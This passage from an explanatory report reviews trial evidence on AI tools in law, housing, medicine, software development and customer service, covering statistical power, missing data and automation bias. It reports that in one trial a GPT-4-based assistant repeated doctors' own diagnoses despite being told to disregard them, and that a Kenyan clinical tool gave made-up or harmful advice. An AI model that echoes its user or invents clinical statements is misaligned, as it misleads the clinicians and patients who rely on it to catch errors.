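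### What happened when researchers randomized lawyers

Researchers randomized legal help and followed cases to their end long before language models existed. Legal aid programs often have more applicants than they can serve, so they can choose by lottery who gets help.

*How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports a randomized trial of 184 people facing eviction in Massachusetts. All received initial instruction or advice. The researchers then randomly assigned 85 to an offer of full representation by a lawyer and 99 to more limited help, mainly a lawyer who could negotiate for them on the day of a hearing. People in the first group received an average of 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time, and those in the second about 1.7 hours.

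Despite this large difference, Greiner and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on whether people kept their homes, on what they owed, or on any other outcome. The trial could detect only large effects. For an outcome that occurs in about half of cases, it had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 21 percentage points from full representation. Both groups had legal help, so the result also does not show that lawyers are useless.

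The court's procedures may be part of the explanation. Only seven of the 137 cases that went to court had a hearing with evidence, and most ended in an agreement, so lawyers had few opportunities to argue a case. Greiner and colleagues cite two older trials, published by Stapleton and Teitelbaum in 1972, that offered lawyers to young people accused of offenses. In one court the offer reduced the rate of delinquency findings from 56% to 40%, but in the other it made no discernible difference. Stapleton and Teitelbaum attributed the lack of effect in the second court to informal procedures that let judges discourage lawyers from asserting their clients' rights.

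These findings matter for AI because a better legal argument may not help a client if the court never considers it. A trial that measured only the quality of the argument would miss this. Ten extra hours of a lawyer's time had no detectable effect in 184 cases, so a trial of an AI tool that saves the lawyer an hour would probably need thousands of cases to detect one.

### Trials with tenants

Such a trial may be possible in Los Angeles County, where tenants facing eviction often lose without taking part. In 2023 more than half never filed an answer, the written response to a landlord's lawsuit. About a third of cases ended in a default judgment, which a landlord can win when the tenant does not respond. Nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants.

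Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* describes a randomized trial now under way with the county's Superior Court. It tests redesigned paper notices, text-message reminders and free remote access to court documents, rather than AI. The researchers plan to evaluate three further tools:

- An AI that helps court staff find legal errors before the court enters a default judgment.
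- An AI that asks people about their situation and refers them to suitable legal help.
- An online platform, also using AI, where the two sides can try to settle a dispute.

Court records could show whether tenants file answers and avoid default judgments, even when the tenants never reply to a survey. But filing an answer is only a process measure, because a tenant can file one and still lose the home. To evaluate the error-checking tool, someone would also have to review the judgments it did not flag, which correspond to the green signals in the Kenyan clinics.

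A trial in the London borough of Southwark is designed to measure what happens to clients who use AI directly. Half of the residents selected will be offered a chatbot that gives housing advice and drafts letters to landlords or the council, according to the Centre for Homelessness Impact's *AI chatbot to offer housing advice*. Arundel and Whelan's *Building Capacity for AI and Evaluation in Homelessness Prevention* puts the trial at about 9,000 households. Results are due in spring 2027.

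*Before we bet big on AI, we need evidence it drives impact* (Arundel, 2025) gives the outcome as the number of homelessness duties owed, meaning cases in which the council has a legal duty to help someone who is homeless or at risk. This reflects people's lives much more directly than an adviser's opinion, but a lower number is not always better. The number would fall if a chatbot helped people keep their homes, but also if it wrongly told them they had no right to help. It could rise if the chatbot helped eligible people apply. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would need to know where people were living as well as what the council owed them.

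### People who sue without a lawyer

Many people already use chatbots for legal problems outside randomized trials. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analyzed about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts and found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% afterward. This evidence is observational, and other changes over the same period may have contributed to the rise.

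Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI writing in complaints, such as typical vocabulary and sentences of similar length. In civil rights cases and a broad category of other statutory cases, the share of freely written complaints with a strong AI-like style rose by 13.9 percentage points. These complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Cohen-Sasson found no sign that the plaintiffs won more often.

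*The New Pro Se* does not establish that AI made these complaints fail. The study inferred AI use from writing style, and some complaints written before ChatGPT also met the threshold. AI may also have enabled people with weaker cases to sue. Timing could matter too, because the study compares outcomes only in cases that have ended. Complaints with an AI-like style tend to be newer because the style became more common over time. A new case that has already ended is more likely to have been dismissed early.

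### Harms that no trial has measured

None of the completed trials of language models described here measured whether AI caused someone to miss a deadline, give up a valid defense or file something that damaged their case. A tenant who gets the wrong date from a chatbot may lose by default, but the court record would show only that the tenant didn't file an answer. Comparing default rates between randomized groups could reveal such a harm even if nobody knew why each tenant defaulted.

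Lost defenses are harder to detect. In many American courts, defendants who leave certain defenses out of their first response cannot raise them later. A tenant might file a well-written answer on time but omit the landlord's failure to make repairs, then accept a settlement without knowing that a better one was possible. The case would look like a success in the court record, and a lawyer would have to learn the facts from the tenant and compare them with the answer to find the omission.

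A person who submits a bad filing can face a penalty or lose credibility with the court. The filing also takes up the opponent's and the judge's time, as the brief with made-up citations did.

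## What can null results and missing participants hide?

Null results can hide harm as well as benefit. Most trials of generative AI in medicine are too small to detect a modest or rare harm. Harm is even harder to detect when participants drop out, ignore the AI, or use it despite being in the control arm. Published reports often omit the details readers need to judge how serious these problems are, and some results may never be published.

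### What trial reports leave out

*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 reports of 73 medical trials, nearly all of which tested language models. The median trial had 100 participants. The review compared each report with CONSORT-AI, which in 2020 extended the CONSORT checklist for reporting trials to cover details specific to AI. Some of these details appear in the table.

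| What a report should describe | Reports that did so fully |
|---|---|
| What the AI produced | 94.6% |
| How its output affected decisions | 51.5% |
| Whether and how others can get access to the AI or its code | 41.9% |
| Any analysis of the AI's errors, or why there was none | 36.5% |
| Which version of the AI the trial used | 23.0% |
| What happened when the input was poor or missing | 0% |

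Ko and colleagues broke each item into several questions and counted it as fully reported only if the report answered all that applied. Some of the 77% of reports that did not fully report the version named a model but didn't say, for example, whether it had changed during the trial. A report can meet the item on errors by explaining why nobody analyzed them, so the share of trials that looked for errors systematically may be lower than 36.5%.

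The version matters because several models have been called "GPT-4", and companies often update chatbots without announcing it. If a company did this halfway through a trial, a null result could be the average of a helpful version and a harmful one. Settings matter too. In a simulation that Ko and colleagues cite, researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o the same four emergency cases. When the cases included the physical examination, its leading diagnosis was always right at the lowest randomness setting, but right only 89.4% of the time at a higher one. Agweyu and colleagues report the Kenyan trial more fully, naming the release of GPT-4o they used, giving its settings and making the complete instructions public.

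Reports on AI tools for patients and other laypeople rarely explained how the output contributed to decisions. Six of 38 did, compared with all 23 reports on tools for clinicians. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether a null result means that the advice was harmless or that nobody followed it.

Earlier reviews found some of the same gaps. Kale, Dennison and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, found that the median report of 65 AI trials complied with 90% of CONSORT-AI, but reports often omitted the AI's version. The much lower figures in the 2026 review do not show that reporting has become worse, because that review used a strict rating rule and covered only generative AI. Few researchers seem to use the CONSORT-AI checklist. Ten of the 65 trials in the 2024 review cited it, as did nine of the 74 reports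 in the 2026 review. Only three of the 52 journals in the 2024 review explicitly endorsed or required it.

Reports can also omit harm to patients, which is different from an error by the AI. A doctor may catch a wrong diagnosis before it hurts anyone, and a correct one can lead to a treatment with serious side effects. Kale's plan for a review of both, *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, notes that preliminary searches often found trial reports with no mention of adverse events. That could mean that none occurred or that nobody looked for them. Under the general CONSORT checklist, researchers should state how they assessed harms and list all of them for each arm, which would show readers which explanation is right.

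### Results that never appear

A review of published trials cannot count unpublished ones, but published trial plans give some indication of how many there are. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) found 21 published plans for AI trials, only five of which had published results by November 2024. The publication dates imply that at least 11 of the 16 plans without results were from 2022 or earlier. Some of these trials may have been delayed or still running. Others may have had null results that researchers did not write up or journals did not accept.

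Null results sometimes reach journals. Eight of the 19 completed trials that Zhong and colleagues found did not have a positive primary outcome. The reports of these eight trials were about as complete as those of the positive trials, although 19 trials are too few to rule out a difference.

Unpublished null results matter because, together, they could reveal a harm that each trial is too small to detect. Suppose an AI tool lowers scores on a skill test by 0.2 standard deviations (SD). A trial with 50 people in each arm estimates this effect with a standard error of √(2/50), or 0.2 SD, so its result is statistically significant only if the measured drop is at least 1.96 × 0.2, or 0.39 SD, which happens in about one trial in six. If journals publish only significant results, readers will see only the few trials that estimate the harm at about twice its real size or more. If ten such trials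 are all published, an analysis that combines them has a nearly 90% chance of detecting the harm, and its estimate will be correct on average.

Researchers can also hide a null result in a published paper. If they measure ten unrelated outcomes that the AI does not affect, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁰). They could then present that outcome as the main finding. Under the CONSORT checklist, researchers should report the trial's registration number, where to find the original plan, and any important changes to it, so that readers can detect such a switch. Hopewell and colleagues add that the abstracts of trial reports frequently distort the results, and many people read only the abstract.

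### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each arm needs approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The difference between the rates is squared, so detecting half the difference takes about four times as many people.

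The treatment failure rate in the Kenyan trial was about 2%. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, which would mean that the AI prevented a quarter of failures, researchers would need

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.000025,

or about 10,800 patients per arm. That would be enough if they randomized each patient separately. The Kenyan researchers instead randomized clinical officers, each of whom treated about 91 patients in the trial. If the correlation between patients of the same officer is 0.01, a plausible but assumed value, the variance is 1 + 90 × 0.01, or 1.9 times as large. The requirement then rises to about 20,500 patients per arm.

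With about 4,700 participants per arm, the trial had only about a one-in-four chance, under these assumptions, of detecting a one-quarter reduction in treatment failures. The researchers had planned for a much larger effect, so the null result is weak evidence about whether the AI has a benefit of this size.

The same limit applies to harm, slightly more strongly because a higher event rate varies more by chance. Researchers would need about 13,800 patients per arm to detect a *rise* from 2.0% to 2.5%, even without clustering. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still. Agweyu and colleagues report, based on simulations run after the first results, that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events. They decided not to extend the trial.

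A trial of the median size in the 2026 review, with 50 people per arm, would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting even a harm that doubles the rate of a bad outcome from 10% to 20%.

### Harms that nobody saw

Reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events in the Kenyan trial to the AI. To see how much reassurance this provides, suppose the AI causes a certain kind of serious harm in a fraction *p* of patients. The probability that it causes none among *n* independent patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, makes this probability 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that *p* is approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

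With 4,693 patients in the AI arm, the rule gives 3/4,693, or about 1 in 1,560. If clinics used the tool for a million visits, a harm at that rate would affect roughly 640 people. In a trial with 50 people in the AI arm, a harm that never occurred during the trial could still affect about 1 person in 17.

These figures assume that someone would recognize that the AI caused the harm. That may be realistic if the software recommends ten times the correct dose, but it is much less realistic if a reassuring green signal leads an officer to stop asking questions. If the patient then dies of something the officer missed, reviewers may see an ordinary missed diagnosis. Comparing death rates between the trial arms would capture such cases, but it requires far more patients.

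The rule of three can also be used to estimate how much checking is enough. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) considers a worker who wants to stop checking an AI's drafts once errors are so rare that checking takes more time than it saves, which in this example happens at an error rate of about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the AI is that accurate, someone would first have to check 352 drafts and find no errors, and the result would apply only to drafts of the same kind.

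### Why "no significant difference" does not mean safe

In the Kenyan trial, the adjusted odds ratio for deaths and hospital admissions was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.94). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds of a serious event to an increase of over 90%. The lack of a significant difference is a poor reason to call the tool safe.

To show safety, researchers have to rule out any increase in harm beyond a non-inferiority margin. If the margin in the Kenya trial had been a 25% increase in the odds, the result for deaths and hospital admissions would have been far from passing. The result for treatment failure would have passed, because its interval ended at 1.08, below 1.25. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that the AI did not make common failures much more frequent, but hardly any evidence about the worst outcomes.

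But researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, or they could always pick one that the tool meets. Agweyu and colleagues did not set one, and they warn that finding no difference does not show equal safety.

If regulators accepted "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, a company that wants its product to look safe would benefit from running a small trial. With fewer participants, the confidence interval is wider and a real harm is less likely to be statistically significant. If regulators instead required the trial to rule out any harm above a set margin, the company would have a reason to run a larger one, because only a precise result can do that.

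### Patients whom nobody could reach

In the Kenyan trial, researchers could not reach 61 patients in the AI arm and 29 in the control arm. Agweyu and colleagues left these patients out of the main analysis because they made up only about 1% of the total. But treatment failure was also rare, so even these few missing patients could have changed the result.

One way to find out how much is to calculate the failure rates under extreme assumptions about the missing patients.

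| Assumption about the missing patients | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the main analysis | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Treatment failed for one in ten in each arm | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Treatment failed for all those in the AI arm and none in the control arm | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Treatment failed for all those in the control arm and none in the AI arm | 2.1% | 2.6% |

In the third row, for example, the rate in the AI arm is (102 + 61)/(4,693 + 61), or 3.4%. In that scenario, the trial would have found a statistically significant harm, even after a rough allowance for clustering. The opposite extreme would have favored the AI, but not significantly.

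Neither extreme is plausible, because each assumes that treatment failed for every missing patient in one arm and none in the other. The second row is more realistic, and it leaves the difference between the arms almost unchanged. But the imbalance in missing patients still needs an explanation. Patients didn't know which arm they were in, so they probably didn't stop answering because of the AI. The arms were unevenly spread across the clinics, and patients at some clinics may have been harder to reach. More patients in the AI arm may also have been unreachable because they were in hospital or had gone elsewhere for care.

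The main analysis also excluded 254 patients who had seen more than one clinical officer from the same arm. Agweyu and colleagues mention follow-up reviews as one reason patients saw several officers, and patients who are not getting better are more likely to need them. The exclusion could therefore have removed some treatment failures. The numbers were similar in both arms (130 and 124), so the exclusion probably affected the overall failure rate more than the comparison between arms.

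Bounds are useful only when few outcomes are missing. In the earlier study at the same clinics, callers reached about 40% of patients, and 3.8% of those reached in the AI group were not feeling better. The share for the whole group could be anywhere from about 1.5%, if all the patients not reached were feeling better, to over 60%, if none of them were. The bounds on applicants' outcomes would be similarly wide in hiring trials where most applicants drop out and nobody follows up with them.

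### When the arms are too much alike

When some people in the AI arm never use the tool, the arms become more alike, and the measured benefit or harm shrinks toward zero. The same happens when people in the control arm use the tool or pick up ideas from colleagues who have it, a problem called contamination.

As a rough rule, the measured effect equals the true effect multiplied by the difference between the arms in the share of patients for whom clinicians use the AI. Suppose an AI lowers the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5% when clinicians use it, but they use it for only 80% of patients in the AI arm and for 20% in the control arm. The failure rates are then 1.6% in the AI arm and 1.9% in the control arm. The difference shrinks from 0.5 percentage points to 0.3, so the trial needs about 30,000 patients per arm to detect it instead of 10,800, before any allowance for clustering.

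In the Kenyan trial, officers ignored some of the AI's warnings, and a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the control arm access to it. The researchers recorded 45 protocol violations from this error, which is too few to matter much, and the login system otherwise kept the control arm from using the AI. But officers from both arms worked in the same clinics and could have talked about what they had learned from the AI.

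Bias toward zero is dangerous when a trial tests whether an AI does harm, because it makes the harm look smaller. If the AI above instead raised the failure rate by 0.5 points, the trial would measure an increase of only 0.3. Researchers often treat this bias as harmless because, in a trial of benefit, it makes them understate the benefit. Non-use and contamination can also help a harmful tool pass a non-inferiority test, because they make the two arms' results more similar.

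Contamination is likely to increase as more people use chatbots on their own. A hospital can switch off its own software for the control arm, but it can't easily prevent a doctor from asking a chatbot on a phone. To interpret a null result, readers therefore need to know how much AI each arm actually used.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Surveys can't reliably replace missing outcomes because participants can be very wrong about whether AI helped them, as a trial with software developers shows. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for the research organization METR and paid them $150 an hour. The developers worked on large, publicly available software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as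 fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer was allowed to use AI.

The developers completed 246 tasks. Beforehand, they expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Among outside experts, economists predicted a time saving of 39% and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

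The trial tested AI tools from early 2025 on people who knew their code extremely well, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools or other developers. The more lasting lesson is that the developers misjudged how the tools affected their speed. They believed AI had cut their working time by 20%, but even the most favorable end of the confidence interval was a slight slowdown. The legal aid workers who reported being more productive with AI could have made the same mistake.

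The size of the slowdown depends on how one calculates it. Lijo reanalyzed the data and got 19% for the average proportional change per task and 24% for the change in total time. The figure is 34% if one doesn't correct for the tasks with AI being, by chance, somewhat harder. All three figures show a slowdown, but a reader who saw only one would think the result was more exact than it is.

Lijo also calculated that AI could have sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The range is wide because each task was done only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody can know how long it would have taken the other way. For the same reason, an average effect of zero may mean that the AI changed nothing, or that it helped some people and harmed others about equally.

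Becker and colleagues checked several of the problems described above. In a sample of screen recordings, developers did not prompt an AI in 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed, and they used AI in 3 of 54 tasks where it was forbidden. If anything, this made the slowdown look smaller than it was. Data on time spent making changes after a colleague's review were missing for about 12% of tasks. The researchers assumed that these changes took an hour in one arm and no time in the other, and then the reverse. The estimated slowdown was 14% under one assumption and 23% under the other, so the missing data could not explain the slowdown.

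Developers also left 13 tasks unfinished, seven without AI and six with it. Among developers who finished all their tasks, the slowdown was 21%. However, in an early sign of trouble, one developer said after the trial that they would be unlikely to take part again because they did not want to do half their work without AI.

### Developers who would not work without AI

By the next trial, that attitude had become common enough to undermine the results. In an experiment that began in August 2025, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both are null results, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to how much AI helped.

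The people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were missing from the trial. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

A few withheld tasks can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. For all ten, AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial measures a saving of 10%. Randomizing those nine perfectly does not correct the error, because the developer withheld the tenth before randomization.

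Other tasks were lost after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the hardest of these tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how much time they had spent on each task, since they often worked on something else while waiting.

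METR concludes that the estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI sped up these developers. This is plausible and fits what the developers said in interviews. But the developers held back tasks based on how much they expected AI to help, and the first trial had shown that such expectations could be badly wrong. The conclusion therefore depends partly on the developers' own judgment, which the trials were meant to replace. METR acknowledges that this judgment can be unreliable.

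METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people unwilling to give up AI. The new developers worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The difference between the two trials' results is therefore not a clean measure of progress in AI.

METR is considering several changes, each with disadvantages. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments might persuade more people to agree to work without AI. Giving everyone the same tasks would prevent developers from holding any back, but the tasks would no longer be their own work. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also make them less likely to hold tasks back, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise.

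The same problem could affect a trial that looks for harm. People who rely heavily on AI are the most likely to refuse an arm without it, and they may also have lost the most skill or check its answers least. People also refuse to give up tools that work well, so a refusal is not itself evidence of harm. But if heavy users stay out of a trial, it may find no harm among its participants even if there is a lot among those who refused.

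## Do people catch the AI's mistakes?

People often miss the AI's mistakes. When researchers plant wrong advice in an AI's output, many people follow it, including doctors trained to check it. But people also reject a lot of correct advice, and in the Kenyan clinics described earlier this was the more common failure. Most of the evidence comes from vignette studies. The smaller body of evidence from real use comes mainly from a review of patient records at those clinics and a field trial at the Chinese company Alibaba, neither of which involved planted errors.

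### Why accuracy is not enough

Overall accuracy mixes the share of wrong outputs that people accept (overreliance) with the share of right outputs that they reject (underreliance).

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 75 right. Anyone who rejects an answer ends up with the opposite one. The first two rows of the table describe imaginary users. The third is calculated from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which the AI was also right 75% of the time. The calculation assumes that people who rejected a wrong answer ended up with the right one.

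| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| User who catches every mistake but also rejects a third of the right answers | 0% | 33% | 75% |
| Participants in the experiment | 61% | 28% | 64% |

The two imaginary users are equally accurate, although one catches every mistake and the other catches none. The real participants were less accurate than either. They overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI was right in about two-thirds of those trials.

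Accuracy can improve even while overreliance gets worse. With one version of the experiment's interface, participants accepted 68% of the correct advice and 56% of the wrong advice. With another, they accepted 77% and 65%. On the same assumption, their accuracy rose from about 62% to 67%, even though they were hardly any better at telling correct advice from wrong, because there was three times as much correct advice as wrong advice.

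In an art task described in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading AI advice reduced accuracy from 51% to 34%. The participants who coped best with misleading advice tended to be less accurate when the AI was right, possibly because they resisted good advice as well as bad.

### Agreeing with the AI or being moved by it

Someone who accepts an AI's wrong answer might have made the same mistake without it. For example, a doctor may have already settled on a wrong diagnosis before the AI suggests it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that about half used measures that count such cases as overreliance.

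To separate agreement from influence, researchers can record each person's answer before and after the advice. They then look only at cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of those in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

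In the art task, average self-reliance was 67% and average AI reliance was 31%. In a dermatology task with professionals, the figures were 85% and 10%. The dermatology participants were better at resisting bad advice, but they also ignored most of the good advice.

These measures leave out the harm an AI can do by confirming an answer that is already wrong. A doctor may stop looking for a better diagnosis once an AI agrees with the wrong one. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from more than one AI. They usually handled the advice well, missing only 3.9% of the opportunities to correct a mistake. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed 64.5% of these opportunities.

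### Doctors who received planted errors

The most direct test with a language model took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional resources.

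Half of the doctors, chosen at random, had access to the AI's six recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

Doctors who received unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The raw difference is 11.6 percentage points, but the paper's main estimate is 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) because it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the groups. With only 22 doctors in each group, one could easily have more experienced doctors, for example. The larger estimate implies that the group with planted errors had a slight advantage in the factors the model adjusted for. If that group would have scored 2.4 points higher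 than the other with identical advice but instead scored 11.6 points lower, the errors lowered its score by 14.0 points.

The average also understates the errors' effect on the cases that contained them, because half of the cases had none. If the errors made no difference in the three cases without them, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If only those participants were affected, the errors lowered their scores by about 40 points per flawed case.

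These figures do not show how often doctors accepted a wrong recommendation. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for three plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and sensible next steps, so someone could accept a wrong diagnosis and still earn many of the points. The trial also had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the help that correct advice would have provided. It therefore cannot show whether doctors given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have on their own.

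Still, the direction of the result matches earlier research. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that incorrect AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies.

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu responded that the trial's result resembles the effect of any wrong advice. They questioned the cause of the effect, not its size. The doctors may have shown automation bias, but a colleague or a textbook might have misled them just as easily. Researchers could test this by giving a third group the same errors and attributing them to a senior doctor. If that group did equally badly, the trial would still show that wrong AI advice is harmful, but not that doctors are especially deferential to AI.

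How to prevent these errors depends on what causes them. If doctors overestimate AI in particular, reminding them of its weaknesses might help. If any plausible suggestion draws their attention away from the right diagnosis, they may need to think about the case before they see a suggestion from an AI or a person.

A 2026 follow-up with 72 physicians tested a nudge that warned them about the AI's advice. Such a warning can reduce overreliance by making doctors suspicious of all the AI's advice, so it should be judged by whether they reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more correct advice. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, methods that made people think harder before accepting advice tended to help, but showing people how uncertain the AI was had no effect.

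### Should the AI give its opinion first?

One way to make doctors think for themselves is to hide the AI's opinion until they have written down their own. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to two arms and gave them an hour to work through up to six written cases. One arm saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, gave their answers to the AI along with the case, and could then revise them. The AI, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, also produced a summary of where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

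Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The 95% interval for this difference of 3 percentage points runs from about 2 points lower to 8 points higher, so the trial did not establish which order was better overall. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (interval 1 to 16).

Both groups did better than the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources alone. However, this baseline is the AI-second group's first answers, not the results of a separate group. As in the Nigerian study, a second look might have improved their answers even without AI.

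The before-and-after scores are useful because they show the cases that got worse, which an average would hide. After seeing the AI's opinion, doctors improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, its suggestions included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not, even though it was instructed to disregard the doctor's answers. An AI that tends to repeat what a doctor has written is less useful for catching the doctor's mistakes. Developers could avoid this by having the AI analyze the case before it receives the doctor's answers, and showing its analysis only afterward.

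The trial does not show which order is safer when the AI is wrong, because the researchers did not plant errors and the AI alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it. If seeing the AI's opinion first makes doctors more likely to follow it, that order would raise scores as long as the AI is usually right, but it would do more damage in the cases where the AI is wrong.

### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

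Researchers can review records of real visits to see how clinicians respond to mistakes the AI makes by itself. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier version of the tool in the Kenyan trial. Clinical officers had to click a button to get its advice, which they did in 47% of visits between July and September 2024. Physicians reviewed a random sample of 1,469 visits in which officers had requested the most detailed kind of advice. Unlike the later review of red alerts, this sample was not limited to visits where the software had raised an alarm.

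The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%) and considered 37 of them a major concern. The most common problem was an inappropriate medicine. Made-up or inaccurate statements appeared in 50 visits. For example, the AI read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the officer meant "fair general condition".

Officers appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 of the 115 visits and partly in another 42, or 58% altogether. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients. The AI's advice also led officers to remove a risk from their original plan in 67 visits and to reduce one in 51. The paper's abstract describes all 118 risks as fully removed, but its results section gives this breakdown.

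Agweyu and colleagues say that officers followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The 22% seems to be 118 of the 547 visits in which the physicians saw a risk in the officer's first notes. In another 362 visits, officers ignored helpful advice and kept a potentially harmful plan. If we count only the visits with helpful advice, the share is 118 of 480, or about 25%, which is still far below 58%.

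The gap in adoption could reflect officers' reluctance to change plans rather than poor judgment about which advice to trust. Officers made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of visits. Agweyu and colleagues found that in most cases flagged as major concerns, the AI had failed to object to something, such as a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer can "adopt" such advice by doing nothing, but must make a change to adopt advice that removes a risk. Many of the flagged cases were also matters of opinion, and a single reviewer accounted for ten of the 37.

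The review compared notes from before and after the advice but had no control group, so it cannot show what officers would have done without the AI. The same problem arises with the doctor who has already made the AI's mistake. The officers might have corrected some of the risks themselves, or looked again at a wrong treatment if the AI had not approved it. The count of 118 reduced risks against 67 adopted harms is encouraging, but it does not estimate the tool's net effect.

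### Supervising an AI agent at Alibaba

In the studies described so far, a person decided whether to act on an AI's advice. Companies also use AI agents, which do the work themselves while a person watches and steps in if necessary. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field trial of this arrangement in customer service at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace.

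In August 2024, the company randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent and 345 to work without it. The agent answered some standard requests, which made up about 6% of all chats. An algorithm monitored these conversations and called in the worker when it detected a problem, but workers could also take over sooner. Workers in the AI group handled all other chats.

Chats about requests the AI could handle were 16.8% shorter in the AI group, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Customers did not contact the company again about the same problem significantly more or less often. Ratings for the other chats rose by 0.09 points, probably because workers had more time for them. Across all chats, the trial detected no significant change in quality, so an overall average would not have shown the lower ratings for the AI's chats.

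Of 11,069 chats that the agent handled, 7,195 ended up with a worker, and in 81% of those the algorithm flagged a problem before the worker stepped in. Some workers may have been about to intervene, so this does not prove that they missed the problems. But they typically had about three chats open at once, and a company that removed the algorithm could not assume that they would catch everything it had flagged.

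Intervening late seemed to work badly. When the algorithm handed a chat to a worker because the customer was frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower than in similar chats handled entirely by people, and customers were 6 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem. Workers also wrote less and made less effort to find a solution than after other handovers. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, ratings were 0.52 points lower, and there was weak evidence that fewer customers returned.

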